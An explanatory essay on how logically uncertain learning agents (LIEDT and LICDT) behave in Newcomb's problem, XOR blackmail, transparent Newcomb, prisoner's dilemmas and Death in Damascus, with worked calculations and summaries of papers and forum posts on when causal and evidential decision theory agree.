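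Bell and colleagues' theorem requires accurate estimates for the actions that the learner has stopped taking, which normally means exploring forever. For a learner that stops exploring, they prove only the weaker condition that the actions it continues to take must be equally good. Always one-boxing satisfies this condition trivially, so an agent that stopped exploring could keep one-boxing, but it would lose the protection against the false bets in five-and-ten.

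### Accuracy is not enough

When LIEDT two-boxes 99 per cent of the time, the equal-strength predictor leaves the box empty 99 per cent of the time and is right on about 98 per cent of rounds. But on the rounds when LIEDT one-boxes, the predictor is right only 1 per cent of the time.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) excludes predictors like this from Newcomb's problem. Neal requires that the predictor be right with the same probability for people who take one box and people who take two, and that nothing the participant knows while deliberating change that probability. If the agent has computed $p_n$, the second condition fails, even if the predictor meets the first for an outside observer. On Neal's definition, LIEDT's two-boxing is no counterexample to the usual view that evidential decision theory one-boxes, because the agent knows too much about the prediction for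 that view to apply.

### A predictor that sees the actual choice

A perfect predictor puts the prize in the box exactly when the agent is going to one-box, whether the agent does so deliberately or as an exploratory step. The utility becomes

$$U_n = 10\,\mathbb{I}(A_n = 1) - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1) = 9\,\mathbb{I}(A_n = 1).$$

One-boxing is now worth 9 and two-boxing is worth nothing. The inductor learns this because exploration keeps the probability of each action above zero, so LIEDT one-boxes. LICDT does too. It treats its exploratory steps as a randomized trial, in which the box contains the prize whenever it one-boxes and never when it two-boxes. It has no information about whether its action or the filling of the box came first, or which physically influenced the other.

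The perfect predictor needs hardly more computing power than the equal-strength one, since any predictor that can run the agent's inductor can also work out when the agent will explore. "Equal strength" is therefore a stipulation that the predictor forecasts from the price of one-boxing and does not run the last lines of the agent's program.

Orthodox causal decision theory can also recommend one-boxing when the predictor works by running the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers an agent that gives equal credence to being the real agent and to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box and is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, one-boxing loses it $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.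 Neal reaches the same recommendation for near-perfect predictors, which he argues could only work by simulating a person's thoughts. He also shows that if the predictor ran several somewhat unreliable simulations, the participant might do best by choosing at random.

LICDT one-boxes for a different reason. It doesn't consider whether it is a simulation, and would one-box even if the predictor had learned its action without simulating it.

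### Where the choice changes

A predictor between these two extremes shows how much extra knowledge it takes to change the agent's mind. The following calculation is not from the literature, but it uses only the two formulas above. Suppose that the predictor sees the agent's true action with probability $c$, regardless of whether the agent is exploring, and otherwise relies on the inductor's forecast:

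$$U_n = 10\big(c\,\mathbb{I}(A_n = 1) + (1-c)\,p_n\big) - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1).$$

The agent expects $10c + 10(1-c)p_n - 1$ given one-boxing and $10(1-c)p_n$ given two-boxing. The difference is $10c - 1$, so both LIEDT and LICDT one-box when $c$ is above 0.1 and two-box when it is below. But an agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ earns $9p$ for every $c$. When $c$ is 0.09, the agent therefore gives up nearly all of the 9 that it would collect if $c$ were 0.11.

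With 1,000 dollars in one box and a possible million in the other, the threshold is 0.001, which agrees with the standard evidential calculation. A predictor that sees the choice with probability 0.001 and otherwise flips a fair coin is right 50.05 per cent of the time, the accuracy at which evidential decision theory switches to one-boxing. LIEDT would one-box against this kind of predictor at any higher accuracy. The equal-strength predictor is right 98 per cent of the time, but LIEDT two-boxes against it because $c$ is zero.

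For LIEDT to learn to one-box, the predictor's extra knowledge must cover the exploratory steps. If the predictor foresees every deliberate choice but knows nothing about exploration, LIEDT learns to two-box in the same way as it learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. While the agent is deliberately one-boxing, the box is always full, so one-boxing yields 9 and exploratory two-boxing yields 10.

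*Predictable Exploration*, a forum post about possible remedies, identifies this reliance on unpredictable actions as the main weakness of exploration.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can earn less in Newcomb's problem because it has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher proposed an example in April 2010, now called *Agent Simulates Predictor*. The agent can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can still reason about how such an agent behaves. The agent runs its simulation, learns what is in the opaque box, and sees no reason not to take both boxes. The predictor works out that the agent will reason this way and leaves the opaque box empty.

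*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves two versions of this for agents that search for proofs. One party reasons in Peano arithmetic and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic never proves a falsehood about numbers. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box.

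In the first version, the agent uses ZFC, with a limit on the length of its proofs, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. Because the agent's search is limited, Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does by writing out its run step by step. ZFC can prove this, and can also prove that Peano arithmetic's theorems are true. So the agent can prove that it one-boxes exactly when the predictor proves that it does, and that the box is full in just those cases. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that either action brings $1,001,000. It can prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes and gets the money.

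In the second version, which the post credits to Vladimir Slepnev, the predictor now has the stronger axioms but a limited search, and the agent has weaker axioms but enough time to follow the predictor's whole computation. If the box is full, this is provable in Peano arithmetic, and the agent finds a proof that two-boxing brings 1,001,000 dollars. If the box is empty, the highest payoff the agent can prove is 1,000 dollars, from two-boxing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the box is empty.

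The two versions differ in whether the agent trusts the predictor's reasoning. In the second version, the agent can't trust the predictor to be right, so it has only its simulation to go by. A comment on the post points out that the agent's axioms in this version don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is the right choice.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) observes that the two kinds of strength reduce to one for logical inductors. An inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the output of stronger proof systems, so the only advantage left is running time. A weaker predictor has time to compute only $\mathbb{P}_{g(n)}$, where $g(n)$ is smaller than $n$, while the agent computes $\mathbb{P}_n$. The predictor may fill the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, or fill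 it in proportion to that probability.

With proportional filling, the utility is

$$U_n = 10\,\mathbb{P}_{g(n)}(A_n = 1) - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1).$$

If $g(n)$ is small enough, the agent can compute the forecast before it chooses. The proof for the equal-strength predictor then works with $\mathbb{P}_{g(n)}(A_n = 1)$ in place of $p_n$, and two-boxing again looks better by 1. The same holds under the cutoff rule, because the agent can also compute whether the forecast has passed 95 per cent. If the agent's inductor can't predict the exploratory steps, it can't predict them at an earlier stage either, so exploration can't reveal any dependence of the forecast on the action.

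Although the predictor here is weak, Abramdemski notes that if the agent settles on either action, the predictor eventually forecasts that action every time. An agent that reliably one-boxed would therefore keep finding the box full. Running the agent's inductor for longer doesn't help LIEDT, because this only improves LIEDT's knowledge of a forecast it already treats as fixed. Two later designs, asymptotic decision theory and policy selection, are partly attempts to one-box in this problem.

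### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

The mathematics is nearly the same for a prisoner's dilemma in which an opponent tries to copy LIEDT's move. The payoffs are as before (0.6 each for cooperating, 0.2 each for defecting, 1 and 0 if only one defects). Let $q$ be the inductor's probability that the agent will cooperate, and suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $q$. The agent then expects $0.6q$ from cooperating and $q + 0.2(1-q)$, or $0.2 + 0.8q$, from defecting. Defecting therefore looks better by $0.2 + 0.2q$, which is positive for every $q$. LIEDT and LICDT both learn to defect, and the opponent then defects too.

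If the opponent copied the actual move, including exploratory steps, cooperating would yield 0.6 and defecting 0.2, so both procedures would cooperate. If the opponent instead sees the actual move with probability $c$ and otherwise uses the forecast, similar arithmetic to before shows that the agent defects when $c$ is below one third and cooperates when it is above one half.

Between those values, the better-looking action depends on how often the agent itself cooperates, which never happens in the Newcomb model. When $c$ is 0.4, for example, cooperating looks better if the agent nearly always defects, and defecting looks better if it nearly always cooperates. The two are equally good only when $q$ is one third, where each brings 0.36. An agent that simply takes the better-looking action therefore can't settle into always cooperating or always defecting.

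*Predictable Exploration* describes a more generous opponent, NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Copying the other player's probability is meant to reward cooperation, and the small addition is meant to move two NicerBots towards cooperating with each other. According to the post, LIEDT and LICDT still defect against NicerBot. Both treat its estimate as fixed, so neither counts making NicerBot more likely to cooperate as a benefit of cooperating.

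Bell and colleagues prove a general version for learning programs. In a symmetric game against an opponent that uses the agent's policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these calculations and still deny that the agent has done anything wrong. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. Against an equal-strength or weaker predictor, the agent already knows the forecast on which the contents depend, so it has little need for the friend's advice.

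Neal makes this argument for people facing predictors that could exist today. Such a predictor might examine a participant, look up facts such as age and grades, and use statistical patterns to predict the choice accurately enough that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. The predictor fills the boxes, and the participant then has plenty of time to think. Neal argues that taking both boxes is plainly right here, and that the dispute has lasted 57 years because people haven't described such cases concretely. He applies the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma and recommends defecting.

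Neal also rules out any motive to build a reputation, since each participant plays once and cares only about the money from that round. In the models for logical inductors, $A_n$ learns from the rounds of earlier agents, but it is likewise meant to maximize $U_n$ alone and not the total over the sequence. It therefore has no reason to one-box now to improve later forecasts.

The usual reply is to compare what the agents earn. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that the agent one would expect to achieve the most utility is one that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the equal-strength model, the earnings to compare are 8.91 and 0.09.

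Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, answers that the comparison depends on how one measures success. Among agents facing a box with the same contents, the two-boxer always leaves with more. One-boxers do better only if the measure also counts that they tend to face fuller boxes. Schwarz considers this wider measure sensible for an engineer who wants an agent to score well over its lifetime. He adds that even this measure doesn't guarantee that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory wins, because somebody might set out to punish agents that follow it.

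Both sides can cite the formula $10p_n - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1)$. With $p_n$ held fixed, two-boxing gains 1. If $p_n$ follows the agent's policy, one-boxing gains up to 9. Only the first comparison is relevant to the agent's choice on round $n$, but the designer has reason to make the second, because writing the agent's program determines what the inductor will learn to expect. The payoff argument therefore has force for the designer even if no single act of two-boxing is a mistake.

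Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about. An agent that also cared about its twin's prison sentence would have reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against the twin. With the payoffs above, an agent that valued the sum of both players' winnings would get 1.2 instead of 1 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0.4 by cooperating with a defector. LIEDT would learn to cooperate without changing its decision procedure. This doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, where no second player gains from one-boxing. Schwarz says his agent would still take both boxes there, and that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

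Bell and colleagues think that situations broadly like this are common, and give a self-driving car as an example. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the data may well favour careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and drivers know that they are always careful, people cut in front of them, as news reports say has already happened. Careful driving then makes journeys much longer than the data suggested and loses some of its safety advantage.

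## Why the causal version pays in XOR blackmail

LIEDT takes both boxes against an equal-strength predictor, which is the choice usually associated with causal decision theory. LICDT, the procedure designed to be causal, makes the evidential choice in XOR blackmail and pays the blackmailer, even though philosophers use this problem to argue that causal reasoning does better than evidential reasoning.

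### A case against evidential decision theory

The problem first appeared as *Evidential Blackmail*. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a stock-trading program that assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher reads the program's source code and finds out whether the scandal is coming. The researcher asks for 100 million dollars if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. A program that would pay loses 100.2 million dollars on average, and one that would refuse loses 0.6 million.

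XOR blackmail was meant to work as an objection to evidential decision theory even for an agent that knows itself well. An older objection used the smoking lesion, a story in which smoking is harmless but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. But a person who feels the urge to smoke already has that evidence, so smoking gives them no further evidence. This reply, called the *tickle defence*, should work especially well for a program that can read its own goals in its source code.

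The defence doesn't help against the blackmailer, because the agent can't work out whether there is a scandal from what it knows about its own goals. Partly for this reason, Soares and Levinstein (2017) preferred the case to the smoking lesion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They replaced the scandal with termites, named the problem XOR Blackmail, and concluded from such cases that evidential decision theory is fatally flawed.

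The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news", or choosing actions for the good news they would bring. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but say that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the charge because other theories also recommend taking one box. One of them is functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its whole decision algorithm gave a different output. Soares and Levinstein show that an agent using this theory refuses to pay the blackmailer.

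The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* says its author long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for causal over evidential decision theory, but stopped relying on it because an updateless version of evidential decision theory also refuses to pay. For anyone who wants an updateless agent anyway, the case gives no reason to prefer the causal theory.

An orthodox causal agent refuses to pay because its causal graph has no arrow from the payment to the infestation. In Soares and Levinstein's graph, the infestation influences the letter, and the letter influences the payment. LICDT has only a record of what happened when it explored, not a causal graph.

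### The model and the theorem

On round $n$, let $D_n$ be 1 if a disaster occurs and 0 if not, and let $A_n$ be 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't. A disaster occurs on 1 per cent of rounds, and the inductor can't predict which. It costs 2 and the payment costs 1, so

$$U_n = -2D_n - A_n.$$

The blackmailer knows whether there will be a disaster and predicts the agent perfectly. It sends a letter when exactly one of "there is a disaster" and "the agent would pay" is true. The letter goes onto the deductive list, so the agent updates on it before choosing.

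An agent that would always pay gets a letter in the 99 per cent of rounds without a disaster, and its average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01. An agent that would always refuse gets a letter only when there is a disaster, and its average loss is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, about a fiftieth as much.

Yet LICDT converges to paying on every round when it receives a letter and isn't exploring. To prove this, consider the rounds when it receives a letter and does explore. If it pays on such a round, there is no disaster, because the letter guarantees that only one of the two conditions holds. Its utility is −1. If it refuses, there is a disaster and its utility is −2. These patterns have no exceptions, and exploration keeps the probability of each action above zero, so the inductor learns them. Once the letter is on the list,

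$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 1 \text{ and } S_n) \approx -1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 0 \text{ and } S_n) \approx -2.$$

When the error in each estimate is below ½, LICDT pays.

Exploration was supposed to work like random assignment in a medical trial, and it does assign actions at random. But LICDT compares only the rounds on which a letter arrives, and those depend on what the agent would do. About 100 disasters occur in 10,000 rounds on which an exploring agent would pay, and about as many in 10,000 rounds on which it would refuse. Letters arrive on the 9,900 or so rounds without a disaster when the agent would pay, but on the 100 or so rounds with a disaster when it would refuse. In the rounds LICDT compares, paying is therefore never accompanied by a disaster and refusing always is.

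A drug trial would have the same fault if its organisers assigned the drug at random but kept records only of treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who died. The drug would look like a perfect cure even if it did nothing. The causal graph in the journal preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows the source of the error. Arrows lead to the letter from both the infestation and the agent's predisposition to pay. These two are independent, but they are correlated among the cases in which the letter, their common effect, is sent.

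LICDT treats paying as a way to prevent the disaster. This is an instance of the proposed *law of logical causality*, under which an agent must treat any event that would change its forecast of its action as an effect of that action.

If LICDT compared the two groups of 10,000 without regard to letters, it would find average utilities of −1.01 for paying and −0.02 for refusing, and it would refuse. Its exploratory record contains this evidence, but when it updates on the letter, it discards every case in which it refused and lost nothing. Policy selection chooses a response before the letter arrives, so it counts those cases and refuses.

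### Why the blackmailer needs a simulation

The simplest formalization of the blackmailer's rule is that a letter arrives if and only if exactly one of $D_n$ and $A_n$ is 1. Because this rule uses the agent's actual payment, it leads to a contradiction if the agent is disposed to pay and there is a disaster. If a letter arrives, the agent pays, so both variables are 1 and no letter should have arrived. If no letter arrives, nobody has asked for money, so the agent doesn't pay. Then only $D_n$ is 1, so a letter should have arrived.

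When there is no disaster, the same rule allows two outcomes for an agent disposed to pay. Either a letter arrives and the agent pays, or no letter arrives and it doesn't pay. The rule doesn't determine which happens. It gives one answer in every case only for an agent disposed to refuse.

The rule for sending the letter has to depend on what the agent would do if it got one, even on rounds when it gets none. abramdemski has the predictor run a simulated agent whose deductive list includes the letter, whether or not the real agent will receive one. Let $R_n$ be 1 if the simulated agent pays. The real letter arrives when exactly one of $D_n$ and $R_n$ is 1. When it arrives, the real agent runs the same program on the same input as the simulated agent, so $A_n = R_n$. When no letter arrives, $A_n = 0$. The proof for LICDT is unaffected, since it concerns only rounds on which a letter arrives.

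The simulation could also lead an ordinary evidential reasoner to refuse. An agent looking at a letter might be the simulated one, in which case the letter is no evidence about a disaster. Suppose the agent treats every occasion on which an agent sees a letter, real or simulated, as equally likely to be its own. For a payer, every 100 rounds contain 100 simulated occasions and 99 real ones, and the average utility per occasion is about −1. For a refuser, they contain 100 simulated occasions and one real one, and the average is about −0.04, so the agent would refuse.

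LIEDT and LICDT instead use inductors that learn from letters on the real deductive list, all of which reached the agent under the blackmailer's rule. The simulated agent computes its estimates using what the inductor learned from those letters, even though its own letter may never be sent.

### Blackmailers who make mistakes

The theorem came with a broader claim, stated without proof, that LIEDT and LICDT both pay a perfect predictor and refuse a fallible one. The first half is easy to check. The theorem relies on exploration only to keep both actions possible, and the utilities of −1 and −2 are the same when the agent acts deliberately, so removing $S_n$ from the conditions gives a proof for LIEDT.

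For the second half, let the blackmailer be an equal-strength predictor, as in Newcomb's problem. It consults the agent's own inductor and forecasts "pay" with probability $p_n$, the price of paying once the letter is on the list. If $\delta$ is the probability of a disaster, the probability of a disaster given a letter is

$$d_n = \frac{(1-p_n)\,\delta}{(1-p_n)\,\delta + p_n(1-\delta)}.$$

The agent's actual choice doesn't appear in this formula. The agent expects $-2d_n - 1$ from paying and $-2d_n$ from refusing, so refusing looks better by 1 whatever $p_n$ is. Both procedures therefore learn to refuse. With two actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, they end up paying on 1 per cent of letters, only when exploring. Then $p_n$ is 0.01, and with $\delta$ also at 0.01, half of all letters come with a disaster. The agent expects −1 from refusing and −2 from paying. It treats the letter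 as evidence of a disaster, but uses the same probability of disaster whether it considers paying or refusing.

However, the claim doesn't hold for every kind of fallible predictor. Suppose the blackmailer is right with a fixed probability whatever the agent does, including on exploratory steps. The literature does not work out this case, but we can do so with Bayes' theorem. With the model's payoffs and a 1 per cent chance of disaster, both procedures pay if the blackmailer is right more than about 99 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent accuracy, a refuser who has received a letter has only a 33 per cent chance of disaster, so its expected loss is 0.66, which is less than the payment of 1.

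Even a very accurate blackmailer can fail to get an evidential reasoner to pay if disasters are rare and the payment is large. When disasters are rare, most of the letters that a refuser receives from a 98 per cent accurate blackmailer are mistakes, sent when there is no disaster. In the termite story, the payment is only a thousandth of the damage, so even a small difference in the probability of termites makes paying look worthwhile. If the prior chance of termites is 1 per cent, an evidential reasoner pays any blackmailer whose accuracy is above about 51 per cent.

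### The agent that refuses because it expects to pay

A later correction to the theorem covers agents that explore by p-chicken, a rule that makes an agent take a different action when it is too sure which one it will take. If disasters are rare enough, such an agent mostly refuses to pay. The way it explores causes these refusals, even though it still estimates that paying is better.

Let $q$ be the share of rounds on which the simulated agent would pay. A letter arrives on a fraction $q(1-\delta)$ of rounds because the agent would pay and there is no disaster, and on a fraction $(1-q)\delta$ because it would refuse and there is one. Among rounds with a letter, the share on which the agent pays is

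$$P(\text{pay} \mid \text{letter}) = \frac{q(1-\delta)}{q(1-\delta) + (1-q)\,\delta}.$$

The inductor learns from experience how often the agent pays. But under p-chicken, the agent refuses whenever its probability of refusing is below $\varepsilon$, or equivalently when its probability of paying is above $1-\varepsilon$. The agent therefore can't keep paying in more than a $1-\varepsilon$ share of cases, because the inductor would learn this and the agent would stop paying.

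Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the simulated agent paid on 10 per cent of rounds, 99.9 per cent of letters would go to an agent about to pay. The inductor would learn to expect payment with that probability, which is above the ceiling of 99 per cent, so the agent would refuse. If the simulated agent paid on only half a per cent of rounds, the share would be about 98 per cent. The agent would then be free to follow its estimates, and it would pay more often. Setting the share equal to the ceiling and solving for $q$ gives

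$$q = \frac{\delta(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon(1-\delta)} \approx 0.0098.$$

The simulated agent therefore pays on about 1 per cent of rounds. On the other 99 per cent, its probability of paying is slightly above the ceiling, so the exploration rule applies and the agent refuses. The blackmailer sees this refusal and sends no letter unless there is a disaster.

In a million rounds, the agent receives about 9,900 real letters and pays on about 9,800 of them, so an observer who saw only those letters would conclude that it almost always pays. Nearly all of its refusals happen in the blackmailer's simulation. The inductor correctly assigns a high probability to payment when a letter arrives, because the blackmailer rarely sends one when the agent would refuse.

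The agent loses about 0.01 per round on average. It would lose 1.0001 if it always paid and 0.0002 if it always refused, so it avoids 99 per cent of the loss from always paying but still loses fifty times as much as a consistent refuser. The result also depends on how rare disasters are. When $\delta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, $q$ is roughly $\delta/\varepsilon$. If both are 1 per cent, the formula gives a $q of one half, and if $\varepsilon$ drops to 0.1 per cent while $\delta$ stays at 1 per cent, the simulated agent pays on 91 per cent of rounds. Making exploration rarer to avoid bad actions would therefore make this agent pay more often.

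The effect is harder to work out for LICDT as originally defined, which uses the self-referential sentence $S_n$ to decide when to explore. The following estimate is informal and does not come from the literature. An exploring agent takes the action it least expects given that it is exploring, which balances payments and refusals among the exploratory rounds that have letters. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent, a simulated payment leads to a letter 99 times as often as a simulated refusal does, so the simulated agent must refuse on 99 per cent of its exploratory steps to keep the balance. About 2 per cent of all its exploratory steps then lead to a letter, compared with 99 per cent of its deliberate choices to pay.

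Exploration must still account for a share $\varepsilon$ of the rounds with letters, because the price of $S_n$ tends to $\varepsilon$ on those rounds too. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent, the simulated agent must explore about half the time. The theorem remains true, since it concerns only the rounds on which LICDT deliberates, but exploration would roughly halve the average loss, from 1.01 to 0.51. No trader could profit from the excess exploration, because most of it would occur in simulations that never lead to a letter.

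### Empty boxes in transparent Newcomb

The rule that protects the agent from the blackmailer can also make it miss out on a prize. In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts the prize in the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. As in XOR blackmail, the predictor has to simulate the agent's response to something the agent may never see.

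An agent that explores by p-chicken and whose estimates favour taking only the full box can see a full box only finitely many times. Suppose it sees one infinitely often. It takes only that box every time, because a perfect predictor would otherwise have left the box empty. The inductor learns this pattern, so its probability that the agent will one-box on seeing a full box tends to 1. Once that probability passes $1-\varepsilon$, the exploration rule makes the agent take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, which contradicts the assumption that the agent sees a full box infinitely often.

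The agent can therefore see only finitely many full boxes. On every round after that, the predictor finds that the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes if the large one were full, so it leaves the large box empty and the agent gets only the contents of the small box. The agent never sees itself take both boxes when the large one is full, so it gets no evidence that would bring its confidence back below the ceiling.

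In XOR blackmail, disasters prevent such a complete collapse because an agent that is about to refuse occasionally receives a letter due to a disaster. These refusals keep the share of payments at the ceiling while $q$ is still above zero. Transparent Newcomb has no equivalent of a disaster, so $\delta$ is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 for every positive $q$. The only share of one-boxing compatible with the ceiling is therefore zero.

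By the same kind of informal reasoning, exploring by $S_n$ doesn't help the agent. If it has only ever one-boxed in front of a full box, two-boxing is the action it least expects, so it would two-box on an exploratory step. The predictor then leaves the box empty, so the agent never explores in front of a full one. The inductor learns this and lowers the price of $S_n$ on seeing a full box. When the price falls below $\varepsilon$, $S_n$ becomes true, the simulated agent takes both boxes, and the real agent finds the large box empty.

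## When the causal and evidential versions agree

LIEDT takes both boxes against an equal-strength predictor, and LICDT pays a perfect blackmailer. abramdemski argues that, despite these results, both programs are true forms of the theories they are named after, and that the two theories nearly coincide for an agent that knows itself well.

He argues in part that the usual comparisons give the two theories different information. The causal theory gets a graph of physical influences, while the evidential theory gets a table of probabilities in which the choice and the prediction are correlated. If both got the same physical description, it isn't clear that the evidential theory would recommend one-boxing. The predictor worked from facts about the agent, such as its source code, and the agent may know those facts too without knowing what the predictor concluded from them, which is a logical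 question. The textbook verdicts therefore depend on a particular treatment of logical uncertainty, and a logical inductor treats it differently.

abramdemski expects the two theories to agree under three conditions. The agent knows its own tendencies, it treats anything that predicts its action better than it can as an effect of the action, and the environment doesn't react to exploration. He states these informally and has not proved that they are sufficient.

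### Knowing one's own tendencies

According to the tickle defence, a smoker's urge to smoke *screens off* the lesion from the act, meaning that the lesion and the act are no longer correlated for someone who knows about the urge. Similarly, an agent's knowledge of its own policy can screen off everything that shaped the policy from the agent's act.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers. The agent thinks their shared program is equally likely to cooperate 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time. If the agent cooperates, it should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 98 per cent, and if it defects, with probability 2 per cent. But if it knows that the program cooperates 99 per cent of the time, it expects the copy to cooperate with probability 99 per cent whatever it does itself. Its own defection would result only from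 its random numbers, which the copy doesn't share, so an evidential agent with this knowledge defects.

Requiring ratifiability also makes the two versions agree, since it presupposes this self-knowledge. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the requirement so that his evidential theory would give the causal answer in cases where the two theories disagreed. Logical inductors come close to meeting it without being designed to, because they learn how often the agent takes each action.

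*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, also by abramdemski, proves a theorem along these lines for agents without logical uncertainty. The decision problem is represented as a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. The variable $D$ is the agent's *mixed strategy*, the probability with which it takes each action, and $A$ is the action it takes. The theorem assumes that the agent knows $D$, that every action has at least some minimum probability, and that only the actions that look best to the agent get more than this minimum. It also assumes *implementability*, which means that $D$ is the only variable with an arrow into $A$.

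Under these assumptions, the same mixed strategies are self-consistent for both theories. The causal theory removes the arrows into $A$ before it considers each action, while the evidential theory leaves them in. This difference matters only if the action is evidence about its causes. The action's only direct cause is $D$, which the agent already knows, so both theories give each action the same expected utility.

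In an approximate version, the agent can be unsure of $D$, provided every strategy it considers possible is close to the true one. The action is then very weak evidence about its causes, and the difference between the two calculations shrinks as the agent's self-knowledge improves.

Implementability can fail even for an agent with excellent self-knowledge. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses an objection about slips, in which a person decides on one action and does another. A slip doesn't depend only on the person's beliefs, desires and deliberation. If two prisoners tend to slip in the same circumstances, one prisoner's action is still evidence about the other's, and knowing all of these mental states can't screen off that evidence. The paper accepts that a rational person will sometimes slip and should know this.

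Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers think anyone deliberating should regard their own acts as evidentially independent of the past. An evidential agent that followed this advice would two-box even without knowing its policy.

### Treating better predictors as effects

If a predictor can foresee the agent's random steps, its prediction remains correlated with the action even after the agent knows its own mixed strategy. Learning the prediction would change the agent's forecast of its own action, so the law of logical causality requires the agent to treat the prediction as downstream, meaning as an effect of the action.

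Under the law, some events correlated with the decision are still upstream of it. A lesion that changes the agent's desires stays upstream, because an agent that knows its decision has already taken the lesion's influence into account. If the lesion instead made the agent's hand tremble after the decision, the agent would have to treat it as downstream. A rock-paper-scissors opponent who uses the agent's own inductor also stays upstream, because the agent, though it doesn't know what it will play, knows its own probabilities, and the opponent knows no more than that.

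LICDT follows the law because it can't tell from its exploratory trials whether an outcome was caused by the action or by something that foresaw the exploration. It therefore one-boxes against a perfect predictor.

*A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* describes implementability as the shakiest assumption in its argument. A commenter imagines two distant copies of a deterministic agent that receive the same information. Each copy's action perfectly predicts the other's, but the two actions can't cause each other. abramdemski replies that he means logical causality, not physical causality, and that each copy should think of itself as controlling its clone. Each copy then needs its own causal graph. This is coherent as a decision rule, but it gives up the single graph of physical influences that most causal decision theorists have in mind.

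XOR blackmail later made abramdemski less optimistic about the approach. His Bayesian-network framework can't represent the problem, and there seems to be a clear sense in which paying doesn't prevent termites. An agent that learns about causes by experiment doesn't acquire the notion of causality behind that judgment, and he doesn't know where the notion comes from or whether to trust it. Even so, in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he calls implementability the hardest remaining assumption to accept.

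### Death in Damascus

The law of logical causality does not hold in the conventional causal theory, and this makes a difference in *Death in Damascus*. Suppose that Death foresaw even the agent's random choices and has already gone to Damascus or Aleppo, and that escaping is worth 1 and dying 0.

Conventional causal decision theory holds that the choice can't affect where Death is, so it assigns an expected value of ½ to the ratifiable strategy of going to each city with probability ½, but the agent always dies. An evidential agent expects 0 from either city and sees no point in randomizing. LICDT also expects 0, because Death has been waiting in the chosen city on every exploratory trip.

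The difference can also lead the conventional agent to travel needlessly. Suppose it starts in Damascus and the journey to Aleppo lowers its utility by 0.1. If it stays with probability $p$, its expected utility is $1-p$ from staying and $p-0.1$ from leaving. These are equal when $p$ is 0.55, so it makes the journey 45 per cent of the time and gains nothing by it. LIEDT and LICDT stay in Damascus except when they explore.

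If Death consults only the agent's inductor, all of these agents agree. With no travel cost, the two cities are equally good at ½. Death's choice is independent of the agent's random choice, so the agent actually escapes half the time.

### Fair problems and their equilibria

To compare LIEDT with LICDT more exactly, abramdemski tentatively defines classes of problem in which the environment doesn't single out exploration. A *decision problem* is a rule that takes an agent and the index $n$ of a round and returns a utility $U_n$.

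A *fair* problem meets two requirements whenever an agent's probabilities for its actions settle to limits. Any other agent with the same limits must have the same limiting expected utility for each action, so the problem can't reward one decision theory over another that behaves identically. Exploration must also make no difference in the limit:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \text{ and } S_n).$$

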